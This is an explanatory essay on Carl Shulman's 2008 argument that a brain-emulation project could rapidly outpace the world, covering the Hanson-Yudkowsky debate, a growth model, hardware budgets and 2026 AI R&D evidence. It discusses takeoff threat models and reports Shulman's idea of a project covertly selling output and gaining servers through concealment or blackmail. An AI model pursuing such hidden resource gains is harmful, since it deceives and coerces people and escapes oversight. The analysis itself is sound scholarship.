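# Carl Shulman's brain emulation argument for a hard takeoff

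## The 2008 debate and Hanson's emulation scenario

"Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" is a short essay that Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 22 November 2008. It concerns whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces a particular scanned human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Shulman argued that the first project able to run a software copy of a skilled engineer for less than an engineer's wage could set vast numbers of fast copies to work on improving the software. With enough hardware, he argued, the project could quickly gain a large lead over every competitor.

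The essay was a guest contribution to a debate between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. The institute later collected the posts, with the authors' comments, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Early in the debate, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance to one hand-coded AI going suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky to be giving it more than 10%. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that it could come from either direct coding or the emulation of human brains. Hanson guessed that emulation would come first, in about two to six decades, while Yudkowsky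 favoured direct coding.

Hanson reasoned from the economics of growth. He saw history as long stretches of steady growth with a few abrupt accelerations (animal brains, humans, farming, industry), and expected the next one to bring an economy that doubles in a week to a month. Yudkowsky distrusted this extrapolation because the recent trends were produced by human engineers thinking at human speed, and an AI working on its own ability to improve would change what drives them.

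On 22 November Hanson published "Emulations Go Foom", about the scenario he said he understood best ("foom" was the debate's slang for a sudden explosive rise in capability). Shulman objected at length in the comments the same day and set out his case in the guest post. The economist James Miller wrote another guest post, "Billion Dollar Bots", about a different emulation scenario. Hanson complained in the comments on Shulman's post that every reply drew a longer one, and challenged Shulman to write a clear, concise summary of his key argument for the blog to publish. Shulman's second post appeared on 23 November.

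### How a brain would become software

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into three steps. Researchers first record the activity of a living brain. They then map its structure, which destroys the brain. They fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image each section, and trace the neurons and their connections through the stack. Finally, they build a computer model from both kinds of data, run it, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body so they can compare its behaviour with the original's.

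A model of a brain counts as an emulation only if it behaves like that brain because it reproduces the brain's internal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would not qualify, though it might imitate the writer's style well. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

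An emulation is a file, so anyone with the file and a spare computer can run another worker with the same skills and memories. The project needs only one scan of the person it copies. Emulations can also run faster than a brain. At a thousand times human speed, a year of study takes less than nine hours. Because emulations would be fast and easy to copy, Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, thought that they might quickly outnumber humans and do almost any task more cheaply. A project can use its computing power for speed or for more copies, so it could run one emulation very fast while it learns a new field and then copy it.

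### Where emulation stands

Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of even a fly. The largest whole-brain wiring map so far, published by an international consortium in September 2026, is of a male fruit fly. It covers the 166,700 neurons of the fly's brain and nerve cord, and the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human work, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to image an object the size of a poppy seed, as the British funding agency UKRI reported in *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the map covers.

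A wiring map also leaves out how the neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method had yet recorded more than 90% of any organism's neurons at once while resolving single neurons and single spikes, the electrical pulses neurons use to signal. Engineers have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large clusters of graphics processors, but these simplify the biology, and the data needed to make one a copy of a particular person do not exist.

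*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the report's companion summary, estimated that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. For humans, it described an international coalition spending $10 billion or more "in about a decade or more", which seems to be when the project would be assembled rather than finished. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put a human emulation a few decades away. Scientists in a Stanford initiative plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that they will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported open questions about the twin's usefulness and feasibility. A human emulation by 2028, the early end of Hanson's range, looks very unlikely, but one by 2068, the late end, does not.

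AI trained on data, without scanning anyone's brain, has arrived before emulations and already does a good deal of skilled work. The question has therefore changed, and the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* asks whether emulations could come soon enough to reduce the risks of developing superintelligence. In a later discussion of his 2010 paper, Shulman wrote that he did not presume emulation would come first and thought it probably would not. The paper explored what would follow if it did, and the 2008 essay is best read as a conditional argument too.

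### Hard takeoff and local takeoff

Shulman was arguing for a takeoff that is both hard and local. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far greater capability that is too fast for the rest of the world to respond to. In a local takeoff, most of the gains go to a single project or state, instead of the whole economy speeding up together. Either can happen without the other. Hanson forecast an economy that doubles within weeks, which is extremely fast by any past standard, yet he expected the growth to be widely shared. Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution was local to a degree, but it took generations to build.

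A few days before the emulation posts, Hanson had listed factors that decide how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when early wins make later wins easier, and when competitors start with very unequal resources. They shrink when information leaks, when rivals share standards, and when firms need one another's inputs. Yudkowsky agreed with these factors but wanted to add "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He focused mostly on that and on cumulative advantage. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term. In his emulation scenario, Hanson largely applied his original list.

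### "Emulations Go Foom", stage by stage

Hanson's scenario starts with what investors stand to gain. He reasoned that an emulation that costs more to run than any human wage has little direct value, but exclusive rights to one that undercuts most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Even a trillion-dollar attempt with a 1% chance of success might be worth making for society. No one would fund it, because investors would capture only a small part of the gain and a group able to direct a trillion dollars would hear too many smart-looking people making crazy claims. Once a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. At those odds, a billion-dollar attempt breaks even if success is worth $100 billion, a small fraction of the many trillions at stake.

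These projects aim for the highest fidelity their budgets allow, since their first goal is a working emulation that a person could talk to. Few investors tolerate a decade of losses, so most projects fail within ten years, and the others learn from their failures what to avoid. Eventually one project produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, though it may be very expensive to run.

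In "Billion Dollar Bots", Miller supposed instead that someone would create the first emulation at a loss, for the prestige, as soon as rented hardware allowed. A group with $300 million could rent roughly $3 billion worth of machines for a thousand off-peak hours, enough to show that emulation worked even if the emulation needed ten seconds to think what a human thinks in one. Years before emulations mattered economically, everyone would then expect cheap ones to follow, and governments might spend trillions of dollars racing to develop them.

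In Hanson's version, news of a success draws enormous investment to the leader's rivals, while the leader concentrates on making its emulation cheaper. Its engineers try many shortcuts in the software, checking each time that the emulation stays sane. Hanson expected them to find "several orders of magnitude" of savings easily before further gains quickly became hard to find. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that a team that could make a brain model a thousand times cheaper without driving the emulation insane must understand it well enough to upgrade it too. Hanson answered that he meant savings relative to a first emulation that would probably carry far more detail than it needed. That answer makes the early savings more believable, but leaves open how much the same engineers could improve the emulation afterwards.

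An emulation of a skilled worker passes the cost threshold when running it costs less than that worker's wage. An emulation that works ten times as fast as a human can cost ten times as much per hour and still break even. Hanson thought that some project would start selling once its costs were substantially below the wages of a profession with people available to scan. Selling might expose the project's secrets, but he judged that the vast revenue would be irresistible. Acceptance would take months or years, because regulators would have to approve the product and customers would have to reorganise their work around it. Different teams might be the first to achieve a good emulation, to sell one and to reach much lower costs.

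Buyers then put emulations to work throughout the economy, and some of the fastest go to priority projects such as improving emulation software and computer chips. The world economy speeds up, and emulations and their owners soon dominate it. Hanson expected the economy to settle into a new, faster growth rate, as he thought it had after the arrival of farming and industry. He thought people would have a vast new range of ways to expand and reorganise minds, but would make the easy improvements first and the harder ones later. He acknowledged that within a few years the economy might reach still faster growth, or ultimate limits.

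### Why Hanson expected no takeover

Hanson found it hard to see how the first team to achieve emulation could lead by much more than a year. He could not imagine many different technical routes to emulation, so a rival could copy the winner without starting from scratch. He expected most of the later savings to come from thousands of small improvements, and only a few from key insights that one team could keep to itself. Information about progress would also leak. He thought humans pulled so far ahead of other animals mainly because innovations could hardly pass between species, whereas farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads because others could copy them.

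Hanson's model for a technical leader was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team built the first mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart set out to use computer tools to improve computer tools, and he broadly foresaw what was coming, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson took this to show that success depends less on seeing the key ideas early than on factors such as standards, marketing and regulation. The analogy is limited because Engelbart's tools made his engineers somewhat more productive but could not replace them.

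Hanson expected unequal outcomes. He thought the leading firm might make many trillions of dollars more than its rivals, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after starting the Industrial Revolution. This was the most inequality he expected, provided that no strong world government or powerful cartel already existed. He added in the comments that the scenario assumes whole brain emulation without any other form of machine intelligence.

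Shulman argued largely from Hanson's premises, including the easy early savings, but disputed what the leading project would do between crossing the cost threshold and selling its emulations. In Hanson's scenario, the project sold them for the revenue. Shulman replied that by then an emulated engineer would cost the project less than a hired one, so it would do better to keep the copies working on its own software.

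## How copied engineers would speed up their own improvement

Shulman's argument starts with the staff of the project that makes an emulated engineer cheaper than a hired one. In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" he supposed that a billion-dollar project might employ thousands of scientists and engineers, of widely varying quality, who would learn a great deal about the design as they worked. He reasoned that they would still be making progress when the project reached that point, because their progress had brought the cost down.

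From then on, the project no longer has to find and train new hires. It can teach an emulated engineer any missing field at high speed, then make as many copies as its computers can run, so hardware replaces expert labour as the scarce input. Shulman thought a government could give its project enough of the nation's server farms to run many millions of copies at human speed. If thousands of people of mixed ability had made significant progress, millions of copies of the best of them should multiply the emulations' efficiency and abilities. The same computers would then hold a larger and more capable workforce, which he described as equivalent to "tens or hundreds of millions of Einsteins and von Neumanns".

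Crossing the cost threshold does not by itself provide this workforce. A million copies that each cost slightly less than an engineer's wage cost almost as much as a million engineers, so the project still needs a very large amount of hardware or money. Hanson also objected that the project cannot rent out a copy that is doing research, so the copy's real cost is the rent it would have earned. His objection is more about whether a project would choose to use copies for research than about what would happen if it did.

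Hanson had said that his experience in AI led him to expect the harder improvements to be very difficult. In the comments on "Emulations Go Foom", Shulman asked him to imagine studying the relevant work for a hundred years in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. He asked whether Hanson would really be unable to write a superhuman AI by hand within a month. The copies could also experiment on working emulations to learn how human minds work.

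Studying for a hundred years in eight hours requires a speedup of about 110,000. If the computing power needed rises in proportion to speed, the studying would take about a ninth of the hardware that runs a million copies at human speed. The month of work that follows would take a thousand times as much hardware as those million copies, and would amount to about 83 million years of human labour. The comment therefore describes a later stage, after the project has greatly reduced the computing power each emulation needs or obtained far more computers.

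### A model of the loop

Shulman described the loop with three quantities:

- the stock of research, s, is the total number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulation design;
- the hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware the project can use;
- the efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

Research accumulates at the rate ds/dt = h·e(s). Shulman held h fixed in the short run and let e depend on s, but he neither said how nor solved the equation. One reader of the original post asked for an explanation of the passage in equations.

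A simple assumption is that e is proportional to s^p. The returns exponent p is then the number of times efficiency doubles when the stock of research doubles. At p = 0.5, doubling the research raises efficiency by 41%, and at p = 1 it doubles efficiency. Let s₀ be the stock of research at the cost threshold and W the number of copies the hardware can run at that moment. For any p other than 1, the solution is

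(s/s₀)^(1−p) = 1 + (1−p)·W·t/s₀

When p is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p = 1, s = s₀·exp(W·t/s₀), so efficiency doubles at regular intervals. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and s becomes infinite at t = s₀/((p−1)·W). Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must stop applying by then.

Suppose 3,000 people worked for five years to reach the threshold, so s₀ is 15,000 researcher-years. The project might then have enough hardware to run 3,000 copies, matching the number of its human staff, or a million.

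| Returns exponent | Measure | 3,000 copies | One million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | Rise in efficiency over the first year | 1.1-fold | 34-fold |
| p = 1 | Time for each doubling of efficiency | 3.5 years | 3.8 days |
| p = 1.5 | Time until the model diverges | 10 years | 11 days |

With a million copies and p = 0.5, the first doubling of efficiency takes 11 days, the second 22 and the third 44. If p is 1.5 instead, the first doubling takes a little over two days and each later one takes about 79% as long as the one before.

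### What more hardware changes

The number of copies appears in the solution only multiplied by time, so more hardware makes the same sequence of improvements happen faster. This holds for any relation between efficiency and research, not just a power law. The value of p determines whether each doubling takes more or less time than the last.

In the model, steady doubling requires e to be proportional to s, whatever the hardware. Ten times the hardware shortens the doubling time from 3.5 years to four months, but the doubling remains steady. Shulman wrote instead that steady doubling requires a very specific relation between e and s, a different one for each value of h, and that with ten times the hardware "you get an immediate explosion of improvement in software". The relation has to change with h only if the doubling time is to stay the same.

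The claim is easier to defend if "explosion" means a rise too fast for others to respond. A project whose software becomes 34 times as efficient in a year could leave its competitors far behind, even though its growth keeps slowing when p = 0.5. Shulman's argument for a large lead can therefore hold despite fairly steep diminishing returns if the project has enough hardware. With p = 1.5 but only 3,000 copies, the project would take about two years to double its software's efficiency for the first time, which leaves rivals plenty of time to react.

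The amount of hardware can also change the pattern of growth if human engineers keep contributing. When the project can run only a few copies, humans do most of the research, so better software adds little to the total. With millions of copies, the copies do almost all the research, and better software speeds up nearly all of it. Shulman may have meant this when he wrote that diminishing returns could consume the gains if the hardware base was small.

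### Limits the model leaves out

There is a limit to how cheap an emulation can become. Hanson expects the easy savings to run out soon, which in the model means that p starts high and then falls. Suppose that at the cost threshold, costs can still fall a thousandfold but no further. At p = 1, a million copies would find the whole saving in 38 days, while 3,000 copies would need 35 years. The limit restricts how much the project can improve, but the improvement could still be very fast.

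It matters more to Shulman's case how much further engineers can cut the cost of an emulation once it has fallen to a human wage. The first emulation may cost far more than that, and the engineers may use up the easy shortcuts while bringing the cost down. Shulman would reply that they must still be improving the software when the cost reaches the wage. That doesn't quite follow, because falling hardware prices could bring the cost down to that level even if the software had stopped improving.

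Yudkowsky objected that such large savings require an understanding of the brain software. If he was right, the savings would be modest and the loop weak unless the engineers gained that understanding. Gaining it would also let them do more than run the same minds more efficiently, and they might even write an AI from scratch. In his comment about hand-coding an AI, Shulman assumed that experiments on emulations would supply this understanding.

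In the equation, a million copies also do a million times as much research as one. If research output grows only as the square root of headcount, 333 times as many workers produce about 18 times as much research. At p = 1, a million copies would then need about 12 weeks for the first doubling instead of four days, and longer for each one after that.

Even the square root may be too generous for very large teams. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, pointed out that the usual growth models let a big enough team make any improvement as quickly as it likes. In practice, some steps have to wait for others, and only so many researchers can do useful work at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating research raise that number. In Trammell's model, growth still explodes if these tools improve as fast as the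 research workforce grows. It explodes more slowly if they lag behind the workforce but improve faster than the technology. If they improve more slowly than the technology, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

Copies would be easier to coordinate than strangers because they start with the same knowledge, but copies of one engineer would also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell made a similar point about AI, suggesting that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with Einstein and Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. An emulation project could reduce the problem by scanning engineers who think differently. It could also run fewer copies at higher speed, which helps with reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

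However fast they thought, the engineers would still have to test each shortcut by running an emulation that uses it and checking that the emulation stays sane. These tests would take up computers that could otherwise run engineers. A fault that appears only after a month of experience would take a month to find at human speed, or less if the project ran the test copy faster.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proved that growth cannot diverge in finite time if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however much each round achieves. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If the project in the example could upgrade its million copies only once a week, efficiency at p = 1.5 would never become infinite, but it would rise more than 3,000-fold in four weeks. Testing would have to delay upgrades by much more than a week for the project's rivals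 to keep up.

### Measured returns in AI research

Shulman restated the loop for AI in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, using figures from computer hardware. As computing power per dollar rose a millionfold, the labour needed to keep improving it rose 18-fold, or about 20 doublings of performance for about four doublings of labour. If computers had been doing the researchers' work, each doubling of performance would have supplied far more new labour than the next one required. The figures correspond to a p of nearly 5, though Shulman thought the returns had since fallen somewhat.

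Shulman considered software more important than hardware for an explosion because a software improvement can run immediately on existing chips, while a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. He also warned that any other input the research needs could become a bottleneck. In the 2008 version, the loop begins once a machine can fully replace an engineer. By 2023 he expected it to begin earlier, with AI that still had weaknesses but raised researchers' productivity by 50 or 100%.

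Researchers now estimate the strength of this loop for AI software, using a returns parameter, r, that corresponds to p. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress under full automation accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. They calculated that one leading developer's computers could already do the work of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than present systems. Shulman's figure of millions of workers is therefore realistic for AI, however much computing power an emulation would need.

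Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, put it at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Other central estimates in the paper's comparison are 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 from computer vision, and 1.89 from language models. When Tadepalli drew inputs at random from the published ranges, 49% of the draws produced an explosion, but the paper cautions that this figure is not the probability of one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) called this plausible but described the evidence as inconclusive.

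Chan and colleagues calculated that if r stayed at the higher published values and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. They also gave reasons to distrust the values. The data come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some apparent software gains may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made to models after their initial training, which would make them too low.

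The need to run experiments could weaken the loop considerably. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu studied how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and research computing from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted computing power alone, so extra researchers could largely make up for scarce hardware. It fell to about zero when they counted experiments near the size of the largest current models, in which case extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra hardware. In an intermediate case where labour and computing power mattered equally, their equations imply that r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate by itself, and none of the central estimates above does.

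This bottleneck may be less severe for emulations. AI developers keep training larger models, so realistic experiments keep getting larger, but an emulation engineer can test a shortcut on a single brain, and each gain in efficiency reduces the computing needed for the next test. Tadepalli adds the condition that AI must learn to do the research tasks that still need humans, as well as do its present tasks more efficiently. Emulations would meet this condition from the start, because an emulated engineer can do whatever the original could.

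However, the values of r do not apply to brain emulations, because they measure how quickly researchers have found better ways to train and run artificial neural networks. Simplifying a scanned human brain without damaging the person is a different problem, and nobody has any data on it.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers evidence from inside a company where AI already does much of the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

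METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders cannot fully check these judgements, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Doubling the pace seems to have taken much more than twice the labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, estimated that it took roughly ten times as much. Progress also depends on the computing power used for training, so software improvement must have sped up two- to threefold for the overall pace to double. If labour and experiments matter about equally, the labour needed grows with the square of that speedup, to four to nine times as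 much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure further. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

Cotra compared this to each researcher having ten working days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would probably have achieved less. This suggests that Shulman's project may gain more from running engineers faster than from running additional copies, as long as the experiments can run fast enough.

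A doubled pace does not show that r is above 1. Progress also speeds up for a time as AI takes over more of the work, even if each round of improvement is too small to sustain the next. AI companies are getting that boost gradually, as their models become able to do more of it. An emulation project with enough hardware would get the boost almost at once, because its first affordable copy could already do all of an engineer's work.

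## Whether one project could get the hardware and keep its lead

The speed of the loop depends on how many copies the project can run when it crosses the cost threshold, so Shulman had to explain where the computers would come from. In his Overcoming Bias post, he thought a government could easily supply them by handing over the nation's server farms.

Shulman expected that as soon as a government heard about a private firm's invention, it would take the technology under national security laws and then follow the same plan. In the comments on *Emulations Go Foom*, he wrote that governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles than knowingly leave such a firm uncontrolled. Hanson replied that nuclear missiles are only good for war, whereas emulations would displace competitors by lowering costs, as most new technologies do. In late 2026, private investors still owned the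 leading American AI developers, whose models already did a good deal of skilled work. That counts a little against Shulman's confidence, but none of those models could yet fully replace an engineer.

If the state did leave the project alone, Shulman thought the project could earn the money for hardware online. Its fast emulations could produce music, games and books, which it could sell through the website of a company it had bought, without mentioning who made them. The project would then not have to wait the months or years that Hanson allowed for regulators and employers to accept emulated workers. The emulations would also stay on the project's own computers, where they would be harder to steal. The profits would pay for research that would cut the cost of the next copy.

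Shulman's other private route was to approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who could provide time on server farms. The project could contact them anonymously and prove its success through speed, for example by sending a long, complex, original text immediately on request. It might then win them over to its aims, promise them enormous rewards, or blackmail them. The proof would fail today, because any language model can write a long text in seconds.

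### How many copies the money buys

The number of copies a project can run is its yearly hardware budget divided by the yearly cost of one copy. At $100,000 each, roughly an engineer's wage, a million copies cost $100 billion a year. Shulman concluded that a state could run "many millions" because each copy would cost less than a high-end wage, but the number also depends on how much hardware the country has.

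In 2008, far too little hardware would have been available. According to EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms’ Capital-Spending Index Nears 6,800 From Its 2011 Base* (2026), the cumulative capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Oracle and Meta grew about 68-fold between the end of 2011 and June 2026. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the lifetime total for the four other than Oracle at more than $2 trillion. These figures suggest that by the end of 2011 the five companies had spent a few tens of billions of dollars in total, less than the yearly cost of a million copies.

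However, Fitzgerald reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, enough for about seven million copies at $100,000 each. This rough estimate may be too high, because some of the money pays for buildings and chips bought for language models might run emulations poorly, or too low, because a state could also take over machines from earlier years. A government that commandeered most of the American industry could therefore reach Shulman's figure, and could do so more easily if copies cost well below the wage.

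The table applies the earlier example with a returns exponent of 1, leaving out delays from testing and crowding.

| Yearly hardware budget | Possible source | Copies at $100,000 each | Time for each doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Anonymous online sales | 3,000 | 3.5 years |
| $20 billion | A tenth of Google's 2026 capital budget | 200,000 | 19 days |
| $100 billion | A large state programme | 1 million | 3.8 days |
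| $730 billion | The 2026 budgets of all four companies | 7.3 million | Half a day |

Online sales look too slow as a way to start. A website could perhaps earn $300 million a year without anyone asking who wrote the books, but hardly $100 billion. The income would grow as copies became cheaper, but in this example their cost takes over three years to halve for the first time, and the project would have to keep its secret throughout. A deal with one chief executive could provide far more computing power, but the executive would have to hide the loss of a tenth of the company's computers from its engineers, customers and board.

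A state doesn't have to earn the money for the hardware, but it would have to take server farms away from their current users, including banks, hospitals and government departments. Shulman may be right that a government would accept this disruption, though it would have to be very sure of the project first.

### What kind of breakthrough comes last

How much spare hardware exists when the first emulation works depends on what had been holding emulation back. In Miller's "Billion Dollar Bots" it was computing power. His group spends $300 million on a thousand hours of machine time for an emulation that thinks at a tenth of human speed, so each hour of human-speed thought costs $3 million. An engineer on $100,000 a year costs about $50 an hour, so the cost would still have to fall about 60,000-fold to reach the threshold. If easy software savings cut it a thousandfold and the price of computing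 halved every two years, the remaining 60-fold fall would take about 12 years.

No one could keep the achievement secret for that long, and Miller's builders wouldn't try, since they want the prestige. Miller feared that the American and Chinese militaries would fall into a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to go slowly. Several rich governments would then approach the cost threshold at about the same time. The winner might have plenty of hardware, but it wouldn't surprise its rivals, and its lead would probably be short.

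The situation is very different if the software comes late, when computers are already cheap. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as any situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time someone develops the software. The first system could then become many systems almost at once.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) responds to a common argument that cheap hardware would bring human-level AI before 2060. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the software would follow within about two decades. Anders Sandberg, who studied brain emulation at Oxford, summarised the reply in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the main obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can barely afford it. They will have few computers left to run more copies,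 so the takeoff can go only as fast as they get new ones. If software is the obstacle, computers keep improving while researchers search for the missing ideas, and a sudden takeoff follows when they succeed. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

Sandberg thought software might be slow to develop because the work has to happen in sequence. He said 10,000 people working for a year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten years. This may be a problem for the 2008 essay, because if extra researchers helped so little before the breakthrough, a million copies might help less than expected after it. Running the copies faster would partly solve this, though they would still have to wait for experiments. Alternatively, the problem that delayed the first system might be unlike the problems of improving it. Mapping a brain, for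 instance, is slow laboratory work, while a shortcut in the emulation software can be tested with only a computer.

Sandberg expected emulation to depend mainly on hardware, so he suggested speeding up work on scanning so that emulations would arrive before computers became too plentiful. He added that an overhang could still build up if neuroscience proved to be the hard part. Later evidence suggests that it is, because engineers can already run simplified simulations near the scale of a human brain but lack the data to copy a person. Computers will probably be ready before the scans are, unless a faithful emulation needs enormous biological detail.

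An overhang would also remove the stage in Hanson's scenario when news of a costly early emulation draws investment to the leader's rivals. With enough cheap hardware, the first working emulation might already cost less than an engineer, so the project could go straight from having no working emulations to having an affordable workforce. But rivals could use the spare computers too, so the leader's advantage would last only until someone else had the design.

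### The argument over opportunity cost

Hanson's first objection was that the essay contained a basic economic confusion. A firm can profit by selling emulations for more than they cost, but its wealth doesn't make it better at finding new ways to become wealthier. It can spend its profits on research, but anyone else with money can fund research too. He concluded that a firm with an advantage in making emulations would not necessarily have an advantage in making cheaper ones.

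Yudkowsky answered that the researchers would themselves be emulations, so whoever had the cheapest emulations would get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review opportunity cost, which is the value of what one gives up by using a thing one way instead of another. Yudkowsky thought the researchers would cost the leader something, but less than they cost everyone else, and that this advantage would compound.

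Hanson argued that the cost to a firm of using its own product is the revenue it could have earned by selling or renting it, however little the product cost to make. If buying wholesale from oneself were a big advantage, he said, firms would form large cooperatives to do it. Conglomerates come close to this, but they typically suffer from inefficient internal pricing and usually do better as separate smaller firms.

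Suppose a copy costs $50,000 a year to run and rents for $100,000. A rival pays $100,000 to rent an emulated researcher for a year. The leader pays $50,000 to run one and gives up $50,000 in profit by not renting it out, so a year of research costs both firms $100,000. The leader is still richer, because it earns $50,000 on every copy it rents out. Hanson is right about this case, and Yudkowsky's point about the wholesale price doesn't refute him.

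Shulman argued that at first only one project would know how to make an affordable emulation, so it alone could turn money into research by renting hardware and running copies. Everyone else would have to hire humans. He thought this would give the project a vastly higher return on its research spending than its competitors. Selling early would lose it that advantage, because intellectual property is hard to protect and competition would soon drive down the price. A project that cared only about profit would therefore do well to keep its monopoly for a while and improve the product before selling it.

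Hanson's calculation of the opportunity cost doesn't defeat this version of Shulman's argument. The leader still gives up rent, possibly a great deal of money, when it keeps its copies for its own use. But Shulman's case rests on rivals having no substitute, since they cannot rent the copies at any price and no human they could hire would learn a new field overnight.

The sacrifice also depends on how much hardware the leader has. In the earlier example with a returns exponent of 1, a leader with a million copies can make them a thousand times cheaper in 38 days, so waiting costs it little more than a month of sales. With 3,000 copies, the same improvement takes 35 years, and a sensible owner would start selling. Hanson expects the revenue to be irresistible, which is much more plausible for the small project than for the large one.

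Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies compromise by keeping their source code private and selling services. An emulation project could likewise rent out its emulated workers' time without releasing their files. This would keep rivals from simply copying the design, but they could still rent emulated engineers to work on emulation, unless the leading project refused to serve them. The more freely it sold such services, the closer it would come to the market Hanson had in mind.

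Miller granted that a firm with a cost-effective design could earn more from a dollar than a firm without one, but thought the firm without one could borrow all the money it wanted if investors expected it to profit in the long run. Shulman replied that this requires secure contracts and lenders who can be approached without alerting the government. He had also seen a problem with enforcing loans to the leader. It could offer absurdly high interest, but if it succeeded, its creditors might have no legal way to make it pay.

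Borrowing weakens the idea that the leader would win simply by outspending everyone. It does much less to offset exclusive knowledge, because even a rival with unlimited money needs time to discover the design, as Miller's own example assumed. Investors might also stop lending to the rival if they thought the leader was about to take the whole market. The most important factor is how long only the leader knows how to make an affordable emulation.

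### How long the design would stay secret

Shulman thought projects commonly kept technical secrets for at least a few months. He gave as examples Google and Renaissance, a hedge fund known for guarding its trading methods, and said militaries had kept secrets for much longer when their people supported the cause. He noted that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathized with communism, but that it kept its secrets better from the Nazis. Hanson said he had claimed only that human projects leak far more to one another than early humans leaked to chimpanzees, not that secrets don't exist.

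These examples are compatible, since a project can leak too much to dominate for a century and still keep a secret for six months. But they don't account for how emulations would change the risk of leaks. A country whose spies obtained the plans for the atomic bomb still needed years of industrial work to build one. Someone who stole the file of an emulated engineer could run it on any suitable computers, and it would remember how the project worked. A project staffed by copies would have fewer human employees who might talk or change jobs, but it could lose its entire lead through a single theft.

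*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate, found Hanson's view of sharing between AI projects more accurate. Yudkowsky had expected AI systems to differ so much that an improvement to one would be of little use to another. Most developers instead settled on similar neural networks, and improvements now spread easily between projects. The retrospective also found Hanson more accurate about the importance of computing power, which Yudkowsky had played down. Shulman put hardware at the centre of his argument, so only the finding about sharing weakens it. That finding probably applies to emulations too, because human brains share a design and a shortcut that works for one may well work for others.

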